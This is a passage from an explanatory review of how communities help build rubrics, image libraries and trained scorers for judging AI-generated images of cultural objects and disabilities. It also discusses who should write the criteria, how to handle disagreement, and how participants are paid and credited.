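Each lead then assembled a *Community Library* of about 400 photographs. The researchers suggested five themes with four sub-themes each and about 20 photographs per sub-theme, so that no single subject would dominate what software learned from the library. This structure did not fit every community. The vision impairment library had only seven photographs of work in the digital economy, and the Kenyan dwarfism organization wanted its library to reflect 42 tribes. The American lead asked adults to donate pictures of themselves as children, which avoided the need for guardians' consent.

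For every photograph, the lead wrote down why it represented the community well. GPT-4o turned this explanation and the photograph into a prompt, which the lead could correct. The lead also drew labeled boxes around important parts of the picture. At first the leads labeled things like wall clocks because they did not know what would be useful to an AI model, so the researchers limited them to five people, animals or objects that mattered to the community.

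Finally, the researchers ran 100 prompts from each library through three image generators and asked the lead to rate the results, about 300 images, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). One image showed a schoolgirl of short stature standing on a stool to give a presentation. The Kenyan lead rated it bad, partly because the girl looked like an ordinary child in a uniform. She also objected to the stool, from which "you can easily and quickly drop down and get some injuries." The stools her community uses fold up and have another step.

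A grader with the criterion "There is a stepping stool" would have passed that stool. Her comment could easily become a better criterion, such as "The stool has more than one step," but a rating of 2 out of 5 alone doesn't show that the stool was a problem. Thieme and colleagues made written comments optional to save the leads work, so many of the reasons behind the ratings probably went unrecorded.

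Overall ratings have an advantage over the all-or-nothing rule because they let a person decide how much a fault matters. The lead at the vision impairment organization cared whether learners had their hands on the device and were studying with sighted classmates. According to *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), a follow-up study with the same organizations, he would give a high rating to a respectful picture of such a class even if the brailler was drawn imperfectly. A picture with a single row of invalid braille would fail the British notetaker rubric, which has no criterion about hands.

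### Software trained on the ratings

The follow-up study used each lead's ratings to train a separate *Community Scorer*, a version of the small multimodal model Phi-4 that predicts how that lead would rate an image. The researchers tested the scorers on 90 to 120 new images per community, generated from 40 prompts they had written themselves, such as "A blind person cooking." The same leads also rated these images.

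The study compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of images. If $C$ is the number of pairs that the scorer and the lead put in the same order, and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

| Scorer | Vision impairment, Kenya | Dwarfism, Kenya | Dwarfism, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
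| LLaVAScore, a model judge of how well image and text match | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Phi-4 before training | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Community Scorer | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

A tau of 0.50 means the scorer ordered about 75 percent of the pairs correctly, and 0.22 means about 61 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent. Training clearly helped Phi-4. The Community Scorers also did better than LLaVAScore for all three communities, but those differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison did not include a leading model from 2026, which might have done much better than an untrained Phi-4.

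The researchers also simulated a filter that kept only images with a predicted rating of 4 or 5. Untrained Phi-4 let through 95 to 100 percent of the images that the leads considered bad. The Community Scorers let through 20 to 50 percent, depending on the community, and kept 69 to 90 percent of the good images.

All of this depends on one person's ratings. The researchers argue that the leads had spent months building agreement among members and had earned the authority to speak for them. That makes a lead a better judge than a random member, but it doesn't show that other members would give the same ratings. When the lead of the vision impairment organization rated some images again six months later, even his own two sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones). He often lowered his rating the second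 time because he noticed a fault he had missed, such as a blindfold. The scorer had presumably learned from some of those oversights.

The scorers may also fail on the worst images. The researchers removed most pictures they considered offensive, such as people with dwarfism drawn with pointy ears, to spare the leads from seeing them. This left the scorers with few examples of what communities would object to most.

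Both dwarfism leads rated images from the same 40 prompts, so it would be useful to score the American images with the Kenyan scorer. If it predicted the American lead's ratings as well as her own scorer did, developers would have less reason to train a separate scorer for each community.

### Room for disagreement and feeling

Kiden and colleagues set out to build a benchmark. They compiled a list of cultural elements, such as clothing, food and festivals, from the studies they reviewed, and presented it to 34 people in three online workshops in spring 2025. The participants added many more, including posture, hairstyles and greetings. But some of them, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned that no universal test of culture could work. Participants also struggled to explain what was wrong with some images. One from Switzerland called them "kind of off" and unsettling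 but couldn't say why. The researchers gave up on the benchmark and designed a procedure that records such reactions.

Each evaluator begins with a short statement about their age and cultural background. The group uses a fixed set of prompts, and before seeing any images, everyone writes down what a good image should and should not include. Writing the criteria first helps avoid a problem that Szymanski and colleagues found, in which people base their criteria on whatever the outputs happen to contain. The evaluators then generate at least three images per prompt. They rate each image's coherence, their satisfaction with it and their emotional response to it on five-point scales, and answer yes or no to whether it is stereotypical or demeaning. Finally, people from the same culture discuss the images.

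So someone who dislikes an image but can't name a fault can still give it a low score for emotion. The researchers also publish how well each group agreed and describe what its members said, so disagreements remain visible.

In a trial covering eight countries, members of the research team and 16 outside evaluators each used the procedure on images of their own country. They judged 312 images from Google's Gemini and considered nearly three quarters of them stereotypical, and about half of those demeaning as well. The project's total of 59 people seems to include the researchers who took part in the trial.

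Participants did not always find stereotypical images demeaning. The Swiss group called every image of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the images matched an idealized picture that the country promotes to tourists. Ugandans considered 60 percent of the images of Uganda demeaning. They saw grass-thatched huts even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital, and one woman feared that such pictures would keep visitors away. A rubric that treated all stereotypes as equally bad would not capture this difference.

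Scores for emotion were also hard to interpret without the discussion. Irish evaluators gave images of families fairly positive scores, although many of the pictures included alcohol. They laughed at the pints of Guinness, but they also described the accumulation of such details as a series of small insults. A developer who saw only an average score of 3 or 4 would have concluded that nothing was wrong. Evaluators living abroad minded more than those in Ireland, perhaps because they had heard the joke from foreigners.

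The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average across all questions ranged from 0.53 in the Pakistani group to −0.06 in the Nigerian group. Evaluators sometimes disagreed because only one of them had the relevant knowledge. For example, one image of Switzerland showed lederhosen from Bavaria, in southern Germany. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated it as coherent or mostly coherent, while the only German-speaking one gave it the lowest score, so a majority vote would have approved the image despite the error.

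High agreement could also be misleading. The Pakistani and Irish groups agreed well, but each consisted of women of similar ages. A developer who chose groups for their high agreement might end up with groups of similar people. The Swiss group's perfect agreement about what was stereotypical means only that everyone gave the same answer for every image.

The groups were too small to represent their countries. Gemini also sometimes produced suspiciously similar images when people entered similar prompts within a short time, possibly because the software was reusing earlier work. Three nearly identical pictures of a Ugandan breakfast would be poor evidence of the range of images Gemini can produce.

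### Prompts in people's own words

Kiden and colleagues gave everyone the same prompts so that they could compare countries. Bennett and colleagues instead had participants with various disabilities, health conditions and accessibility needs write their own prompts, much as they would in everyday use. The team argues that researchers often lead community evaluations, which puts participants in the position of consumers reacting to someone else's images.

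Letting people write the prompts revealed what they call themselves and the things they use. The researchers sorted these terms into categories that others can use to write more realistic tests. Terms can differ even between communities with the same condition. In the project by Thieme and colleagues, the Kenyan lead preferred "people of short stature," while the American lead preferred "people with dwarfism." A test that used just one of these terms might measure how well a model serves only one of the communities.

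Participants also described harms that involved race and class as well as disability, which a list of prompts about disability alone could easily miss. But when everyone writes different prompts, nobody can tell whether a bad image is due to the model, the topic or the wording. A developer could get some of the benefits of both approaches by collecting participants' prompts and then running the same set on every model.

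### Testing a definition that already exists

In *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026) asked 23 people in New York to test a finished definition, which participants in the projects described above did not have. The definition, from an earlier paper by Corvi and colleagues, was of *erasure* in text: "speech that invokes within-hierarchy similarity to disempower one or more social groups." In other words, the speech glosses over differences between people in a way that keeps a disadvantaged group down. The definition came with 12 patterns, such as denying that a group has suffered or treating two groups as the same.

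Each participant attended one of six two-hour workshops. Participants first described their own experiences, proposed definitions, gave examples and labeled sentences as erasure, harmful in some other way or harmless. The researchers showed them the existing definition only after these exercises. Participants marked it up and then discussed longer scenarios.

Participants confirmed the central idea that erasure disempowers groups and reinforces harmful hierarchies. Their own examples also fit many of the patterns. One participant had said he was Taiwanese and been told "you're a Chinese guy." But nobody gave examples of six of the 12 patterns, including calls to exclude a group. Participants accepted those six when shown them, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers noticed that people tended to call a definition reasonable once they had seen it. Schroeder and colleagues found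 a similar tendency to favor suggested labels.

Participants also disagreed with the definition in some cases. Many labeled hostile statements about white men or straight people as harmful but not as erasure, because those groups are not at the bottom of a hierarchy. They objected to an announcement that told trans women to make their own spaces, because it implied that trans women were not women, but they did not object to a women-only event. Some asked whether it matters who is speaking, and how that question applies when the speaker is an AI system.

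Two of their additions apply directly to images of artifacts. One was the failure to credit the people who created something, as when a company sells mahjong, a Chinese game, as its own invention. The other was erasure through repetition. A participant said that it would be erasure if a system assumed a hundred times that a love story is about a man and a woman, though a single such story erases nobody. Sri Lankans had made a similar complaint about the missing beaches.

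Nguyen and colleagues propose expanding the list of patterns to include the failure to credit a culture's contributions, and suggest extending the definition to cover repeated outputs. The researchers, rather than the participants, decided which objections called for a revision, and a coauthor who had helped write the original definition advised on whether apparent gaps were real or misunderstandings. The researchers did not build a scoring procedure from the revised ideas, so it is unknown whether the changes would improve measurement.

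The sequence would also suit a draft rubric, including one written by a language model. Rowers in Kerala could describe a snake boat, then sort some pictures, and only afterwards read the criteria. Someone would probably have noticed during the sorting that the rubric seemed to reverse the bow and stern. For a shorter session, Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping at least the questions about experience, the labeling and the review of the definition. They also advise facilitators to ask directly what is missing, since people rarely volunteer it.

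### Costs and reusable results

| Project | Who starts the definition | Who can change it | What comes out | Time | What a developer can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieme and colleagues | Each organization's lead, with photographs | The lead, after consulting members | About 400 explained photographs and up to 300 rated images per community | Three days a week for three months per lead, plus members' time | Photographs, prompts and ratings, with access to the photographs controlled by the organizations |
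| Kiden and colleagues | Each evaluator, in notes written before seeing images | The evaluators, in discussion | Scores, levels of agreement and summaries of discussions | Two hours per design workshop, then rating and discussing 39 images per country | The procedure and the list of cultural elements |
| Bennett and colleagues | Each participant, by writing prompts | The participant, by editing them | Prompts, categories of terms and accounts of harm | Time to write and edit prompts | The categories, as a basis for new tests |
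| Nguyen and colleagues | Researchers | Researchers, after hearing objections | Confirmed points, disputed boundaries and gaps | Two hours per participant | The workshop plan and proposed revisions |

The projects took very different amounts of time. One lead working three days a week for three months works about 39 days, while the 23 participants in New York spent 46 hours in total. The longer project also produces the most material for developers, since photographs and ratings can train software directly. The procedure from Kiden and colleagues has to be repeated with new people for every culture, but each round needs only a few.

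At least one other group has used the software from the longer project. Branding in Asia's *Community-Built Image Libraries to Improve AI Representation* describes an international group of people with limb differences who use prostheses made by Ottobock. They built their own image library because image generators kept depicting people like them with cyborg limbs.

None of these projects tested whether an image generator that people use got better. The simulated filter came closest, but it only chose among existing images without changing the generators. The case reports also have no comparison groups, so they can't show how much of the result a shorter or cheaper process would have produced. The three leads said they were very satisfied with their libraries, but people from their organizations are among the paper's authors, and satisfaction with photographs is not evidence about a model's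 output.

A proper test would run the same prompts through a generator before and after its developer used a library. Members who had not helped build the library would then rate both sets of images without knowing which was which. For the vision impairment organization, the raters should include some of the farmers.

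## Arguments over who should write the criteria

In the projects described so far, different people made the final decisions about the criteria. Thieme and colleagues left many decisions to each organization's lead, while Johnson and colleagues themselves turned participants' comments into rubrics. Who decides matters because people know an object in different ways and some have much more to lose from a bad picture.

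### Four claims to authority

People who use an object, or grew up around it, know things about it that no photograph shows, and they are affected by what strangers conclude from pictures of it. Kahn and Kohli (2024), in *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)*, call them experiential experts and distinguish them from domain experts, who have professional training. Their example comes from Togo, where the government used phone records to decide who should receive cash during the Covid-19 pandemic. Privacy specialists worried about surveillance, consent and whether someone could identify people from the data, while villagers worried about what their spouses and neighbors might find out.

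This kind of knowledge has limits. When the researchers first asked villagers to imagine uses of phone data, they often got blank stares. The interviews went better once the researchers explained phone records with pictures and stories, and asked villagers how they would feel if a spouse or the whole village saw their records. Similarly, a cane user may know at once that a handle is wrong but have little idea of a cane's length in feet.

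Makers, musicians and curators have the best claim to write criteria about an object's construction and history. The rubric workshops in India instead recruited residents familiar with the objects. A mridangam maker would probably have corrected the rule about the black discs, and could have said whether the body must be jackwood, as the rubric requires, or usually is. Specialists can also keep ordinary users in mind. Szymanski and colleagues found that dietitians and teachers kept relating their criteria to the needs of the imagined person asking for help. But a specialist can mistake the finest or oldest version of an object for the only correct one.

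Unlike a handful of workshop participants, advocacy organizations can sign a contract, consult their members and complain two years later if a developer misuses the results. Their members can also hold them to account. But these organizations have campaigns to run. Blind participants preferred pictures of braille keyboards partly because these suited their campaigns for public funding, and an organization might be tempted to turn such a preference into a requirement. Leaders can be wrong about their own members too, as the Kenyan lead was about blind farmers.

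The main argument for having developers write the criteria is scale. Johnson and colleagues concede that a company has to cover thousands of communities and cannot feasibly run workshops like theirs for each one. A single inexpensive method might give a small community a rubric it would otherwise never get. Developers also know which criteria their software can check.

But developers may prefer criteria that separate the models they are comparing. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that had teaching specialists help write criteria for grading a chatbot. The developers then looked for criteria that separated the models, and their technical lead said they tried another criterion "to see if one model scores differently from another." This is a sensible way to choose a model, but a criterion that every model fails will seem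 useless. Before GPT Image-1 appeared, a team comparing DALL·E 3, Flux and Stable Diffusion might have dropped a criterion about the mridangam's black disc for this reason, although the disc gives the drum its sound.

Kahn and Kohli compare the problem to designing an airplane. Structural engineers should decide how strong the plane has to be, passengers should say whether it is comfortable, and neither group outranks the other. For images of a drum, this would mean asking makers how the drum works, residents which pictures they want outsiders to see, and developers what a model judge can detect.

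The comparison helps only while the questions stay separate, and Kahn and Kohli do not say who decides when experts disagree. Disputes about facts are easier to settle than disputes about wishes, because anyone can check a fact such as the length of a cane. On wishes, the people depicted seem to have the strongest claim, since an unwelcome image harms them more than it harms a curator or a developer. They still have to settle disagreements among themselves.

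### Living traditions

One objection to any rubric is that traditions keep changing after the criteria are written. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) looked at 57 papers on culture and language technology and found that in 12 percent of them, the researchers acknowledged that their data could not keep up with a changing culture. Zhou and colleagues think this understates the problem. In their view, people keep making and disputing culture as they deal with one another, so a list of facts can record only one moment of it.

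The mridangam rubric already fails images of newer drums that have bolts instead of straps. If makers stopped using jackwood, it would also fail accurate images of the new drums. If developers trained image generators to satisfy the rubric, pictures of the older design could multiply online, and the next group of participants might find the new design strange. This is speculation, but a rubric that developers use for training has more influence than one they use only for a report.

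One reply is to date the rubric and revise it, using the reasons participants gave as a guide. Because the straps matter for tuning, the criterion could require a visible means of tightening the heads, which would allow both straps and bolts. This wording is looser, so the rubric would need its other criteria to exclude different drums. Developers could still make comparisons over time by storing old images and rescoring them under the new rubric. The main drawback is having to go back to the community every few years.

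Some people may also want the old form of an object. A rubric for tourism advertisements can reasonably exclude new designs, as long as it has "traditional" in its title and nobody uses it to judge news pictures.

### Whose agreement counts

Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only the criteria people agree on risks reproducing the dominant view within a community. How much harm this does depends on whether the disputed criterion is a ban or a requirement. Dropping a ban on red tape can help a minority, because a cane with tape can then pass, but dropping a requirement can hurt one. For example, if deafblind people wanted a company's collection to include some canes with tape, and the researchers dropped the request because other blind people objected, a model that never drew tape would get full marks.

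Criteria that nobody disputes may be more dangerous than disputed ones. Requiring agreement gives everyone in the workshop something close to a veto, but people outside it have no veto. For example, seven blind participants discussed the guide cane and agreed that part of it must be white. Someone who had chosen one of the all-purple canes in RNIB's catalogue might have objected. The published table of participants lists their ages and locations, but not their hearing or the kind of cane they used.

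Researchers can reduce this risk with little effort by searching for real objects that would fail each criterion and asking the owners what they think. They can also recruit for differences they already know about, such as deafblindness, instead of just adding more people. Neither step helps with differences nobody on the team has heard of. Johnson and colleagues suggest further discussion to reconcile disagreements, or measures that accept more than one right answer. In a discussion, however, a lone dissenter may give in to end the meeting.

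### Practice and meaning

A list of parts leaves out most of what people do with an object and what it means to them. Zhou and colleagues explain why asking about a culture may not fill this gap. In their example, people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop," so using the word can show where someone is from. Once enough people notice this, "Midwesterners say 'pop'" itself becomes a piece of folklore. Researchers who collect such statements from online discussions mainly learn stereotypes about a group, and they miss whatever nobody thinks worth mentioning.

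Folklore can also persist after the facts have changed. Pittsburgh's reputation for unpretentious, sports-loving people comes from its days as a working-class industrial city, but many of its residents now work in health care and higher education.

Zhou and colleagues criticized data taken from text, but a workshop could have a similar flaw. Residents who know the snake boat mostly from posters and broadcasts may describe how it looks in those images. This risk seems greater for the Indian objects, since participants only had to be familiar with them, than for the notetaker, which blind participants described from handling it. Watching a crew prepare for a race would probably reveal details that no discussion would.

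As a remedy, they recommend a narrower goal, *localization*, which means adapting a system to a named use and audience. Software companies translated the menus of particular programs long before anyone had good general machine translation. Similarly, a rubric could state that it covers pictures of guide canes for slide decks in the United Kingdom. A leaflet that teaches drivers to recognize deafblind pedestrians would need a different rubric, because the red markings are essential there.

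Localization narrows what a rubric is meant to measure, but it only partly answers the objection. An image can meet every criterion for a snake boat and still fail to convey what the race means to the villages that enter it. Developers could avoid misleading people by reporting the result as accuracy about one object for one purpose, rather than as cultural competence.

### Labor without power

A good rubric can still be unfair to the people who helped write it. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing," in which a show of involvement makes an exploitative project look fair. They distinguish three kinds of participation. In *participation as work*, people supply labor, often without pay or without knowing it, as when they label photographs to prove to a website that they are human. In *participation as consultation*,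 designers ask people for their views during a short project but make the decisions themselves. *Participation as justice* involves a long partnership that benefits both sides.

Johnson and colleagues describe their workshops as consultation. They say this approach has the advantage of taking little of people's time, but that it can become exploitative and participants may see no tangible benefit, such as better images.

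Two of them had already criticized such arrangements in *Provocation* (Dalal, Hall and Johnson, 2024), which imagines Thuy, a Vietnamese activist who labels photographs of cultural artifacts for a technology company. The company pays her once, improves its image generator and puts it behind a paywall, so her community has to pay to use what its own work improved. Textbook publishers that used to pay Vietnamese people for advice may now use the generator instead. More convincing pictures can also make impersonation and misinformation easier.

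A developer can apply a rubric to every new model for years, while each participant in India received one small voucher.

Dalal and colleagues list several remedies, including authorship, royalties and licenses. Te Hiku Media, a Māori nonprofit that built its own speech transcription models and data platform, licenses its data only to organizations that respect Māori values, use the data as people consented and pass benefits back. A community could license a rubric on similar terms, but a rubric of ten sentences about a drum is much easier to copy than an archive of recordings. Contributors can also threaten to withhold their help, but this is a weak threat if the developer can ask four other residents or settle for GPT-4o's version.

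More participation also means more work for community members, so it is not always better. Three months of meetings could burden someone who only wants to stop a company from drawing canes as walking sticks. A right to correct or withdraw the rubric later would take little of that person's time and give them more power than another workshop would.

Extending such rights to thousands of communities is harder. *Participation versus scale* (Young, Ehsan and colleagues, 2024) describes a "participatory turn" in AI, driven by academics, civil society groups and regulators. Yet companies tend to make decisions centrally and release one system everywhere. In *Participatory AI? Begin with the Most Affected People* (2025), Young argues that this tension can be resolved, because affected people can direct developers to problems worth solving.

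*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) offers a more concrete proposal for general-purpose models, which force every affected group to compete for the same firm's attention. It suggests a "subfloor," a layer of shared technology, norms and governance for one field, such as journalism, that many applications can build on. For assistive devices, disability organizations could maintain one collection of rubrics for all developers to use. Blind people would then not have to explain braille cells to each company, but someone would have to fund the collection and decide who runs it.

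Power also depends on how researchers record what people say. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) examines brokers, who bring participants into machine-learning projects, and finds a tension between messy discussions and rigid data formats. It recommends ways to handle frustration and dissent. A list of yes-or-no criteria is also rigid and has no place to record disagreement, which is how red tape dropped out of the guide cane rubric.

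### Red tape on a guide cane

Participants disagreed about whether to show the red tape on some canes, which often signals that the user is deafblind. Six of the fifteen canes described in the workshop materials had this tape. Participants attended separate sessions, so people on opposite sides never heard each other's reasons.

The table compares five ways to handle the dispute when the prompt is simply "a photo of a guide cane."

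| Rule | Plain white cane | White cane with red tape | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the criterion | Passes | Passes, unless the grader calls the tape decorative | A model that never draws tape gets full marks |
| Vote, with a majority against tape | Passes | Fails | Canes that many deafblind people use count as errors |
| Make it conditional on the user | Passes | Passes | Changes the result only if the prompt describes the user |
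| Write separate rubrics | Passes the one for white canes | Passes the one for red-and-white canes | Someone has to decide which rubric a general prompt calls for |
| Report the spread of views | Share of people who accept it | Share of people who accept it | A filter still needs a cutoff |

Dropping the criterion is the mildest option, but it would discard what participants explained about the tape, leaving no warning in the rubric against a company banning it later. Separate rubrics would have the advantage of letting deafblind people write the criteria for their own canes, but the two would share nearly every other criterion, and developers would have to keep both up to date.

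Voting is the worst choice here. It would let people who have no personal use for the tape decide whether other people's canes are correct. It can also show a majority where none exists. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) helps explain this by distinguishing *forced choice*, in which a rater has to pick one answer, from a *response set*, in which the rater ticks every answer that seems reasonable.

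Suppose ten people consider a white cane with red tape. Three think it is clearly acceptable, three think it clearly isn't, and four think either answer is reasonable. If a share $f$ of those four say yes when forced to choose, the total share of yes votes is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 0.3 + 0.4f$$

This can be anything from 30 to 70 percent, so the wording of the question or a habit of saying yes could reverse the majority without changing anyone's opinion. With response sets, 70 percent tick yes and 70 percent tick no, which shows that many people would accept either decision.

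Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters for choosing a model judge, using online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The usual method compares each judge with the majority answer. In one case it selected a judge that matched people's decisions on 55 percent of comments, when another judge would have matched 84 percent, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 34 percent worse. Raters could choose only one answer, so the researchers had to assume that 30 percent of those who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic." When the assumed share was 20 percent or less, the usual method picked the best judge.

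The practical advice depends less on that assumption. In simulations, one rating per item with a "maybe" option, for cases where both answers are reasonable, was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it. The workshop rubrics could easily let people and GPT-4o answer "either" as well as 1 or 0. Reporting the spread still doesn't settle which images a company should show. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cutoff as a policy decision, and a cutoff of 50 percent would bring back majority rule.

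A conditional criterion seems best for the tape. It could say that a guide cane may or may not have red markings, but that a cane in a picture of a deafblind person should normally have them. This would record what the tape means without treating either kind of cane as a mistake. It might also settle the original dispute, because a participant who rejected the tape may have meant "that would tell people I am deafblind, and I'm not," which is not an objection to tape on someone else's cane. The researchers could find out by asking whose cane each participant had in mind. They would also have to check the wording with deafblind people, since "often" allows for some who use a plain cane.

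Even this criterion would not ensure that tape ever appears, because most prompts don't mention the cane user's hearing. To ensure that, a developer would have to check a large set of images for canes with red markings.

A conditional criterion doesn't suit every dispute. If people disagree about the length of a cane, measuring it is better. If they disagree about how much decoration is too much for a sari, there may be no correct answer, and reporting the spread of opinions is more honest. Voting is reasonable when a company has to choose one of several acceptable pictures for a cover, because losing the vote doesn't make a picture wrong.

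### Objects a community does not want shown

All these rules assume that people want the object shown in some form. Dalal and colleagues cite Kimberly Christen's research on Indigenous communities where a person's relationship to certain material determines how others may share it with them. A public image generator cannot follow such a protocol because it has no information about its users' relationships to the material.

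If only initiated adults may see a ceremonial mask, the most accurate image of it would score highest on an ordinary rubric but would also be the worst violation. The rubric would also do harm, since outsiders could use its precise list of features to draw the mask. Researchers therefore need to ask for permission before they ask what the object looks like. If permission is refused, they should not write down the object's features.

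If a community does not want a ceremony depicted, evaluators could still score how a model responds to a request for an image of it. The model would pass if it declined and briefly explained why, or if it offered something the community had approved, such as a picture of the place where the ceremony is held. A benchmark that counts every missing image as a failure would lower a model's score for following the community's decision. But not every refusal should pass, because a model may refuse for a bad reason, as DALL·E presumably did with the bean dish maharagwe ya nazi.

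Four residents in an online workshop don't have the authority to give permission on behalf of a people, and one person's discomfort isn't enough to establish a ban. Sloane and colleagues mention Indigenous data sovereignty, which covers access to Indigenous data and its control and governance. That principle suggests going to whatever body the community itself recognizes. Waiting is safer while the answer is unclear, because a developer can lift a restriction later but can't recall pictures that people have already copied. The community still has to make the decision, since a developer that blocked all Indigenous objects to avoid trouble would exclude many that communities would be glad to show.

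A community's refusal may not bind other companies, and photographs of the object may already be in the training data. Dalal and colleagues want researchers to explain the limits of restricting images before a community decides, so that its consent is better informed.

Communities can have reasons to refuse a rubric even when no sacred object is involved. Dalal and colleagues describe queer scholars who noticed that voice-cloning software imitated gay speakers poorly but decided against building a better version, because people might use it to monitor or mock those speakers. Better image generation could carry similar risks, so a low score is not always a fault the community wants fixed. Dalal and colleagues ask facilitators to leave room for participants to conclude that the harms outweigh the benefits. That would be easier if a project paid people the same whether or not they agreed to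 a rubric.
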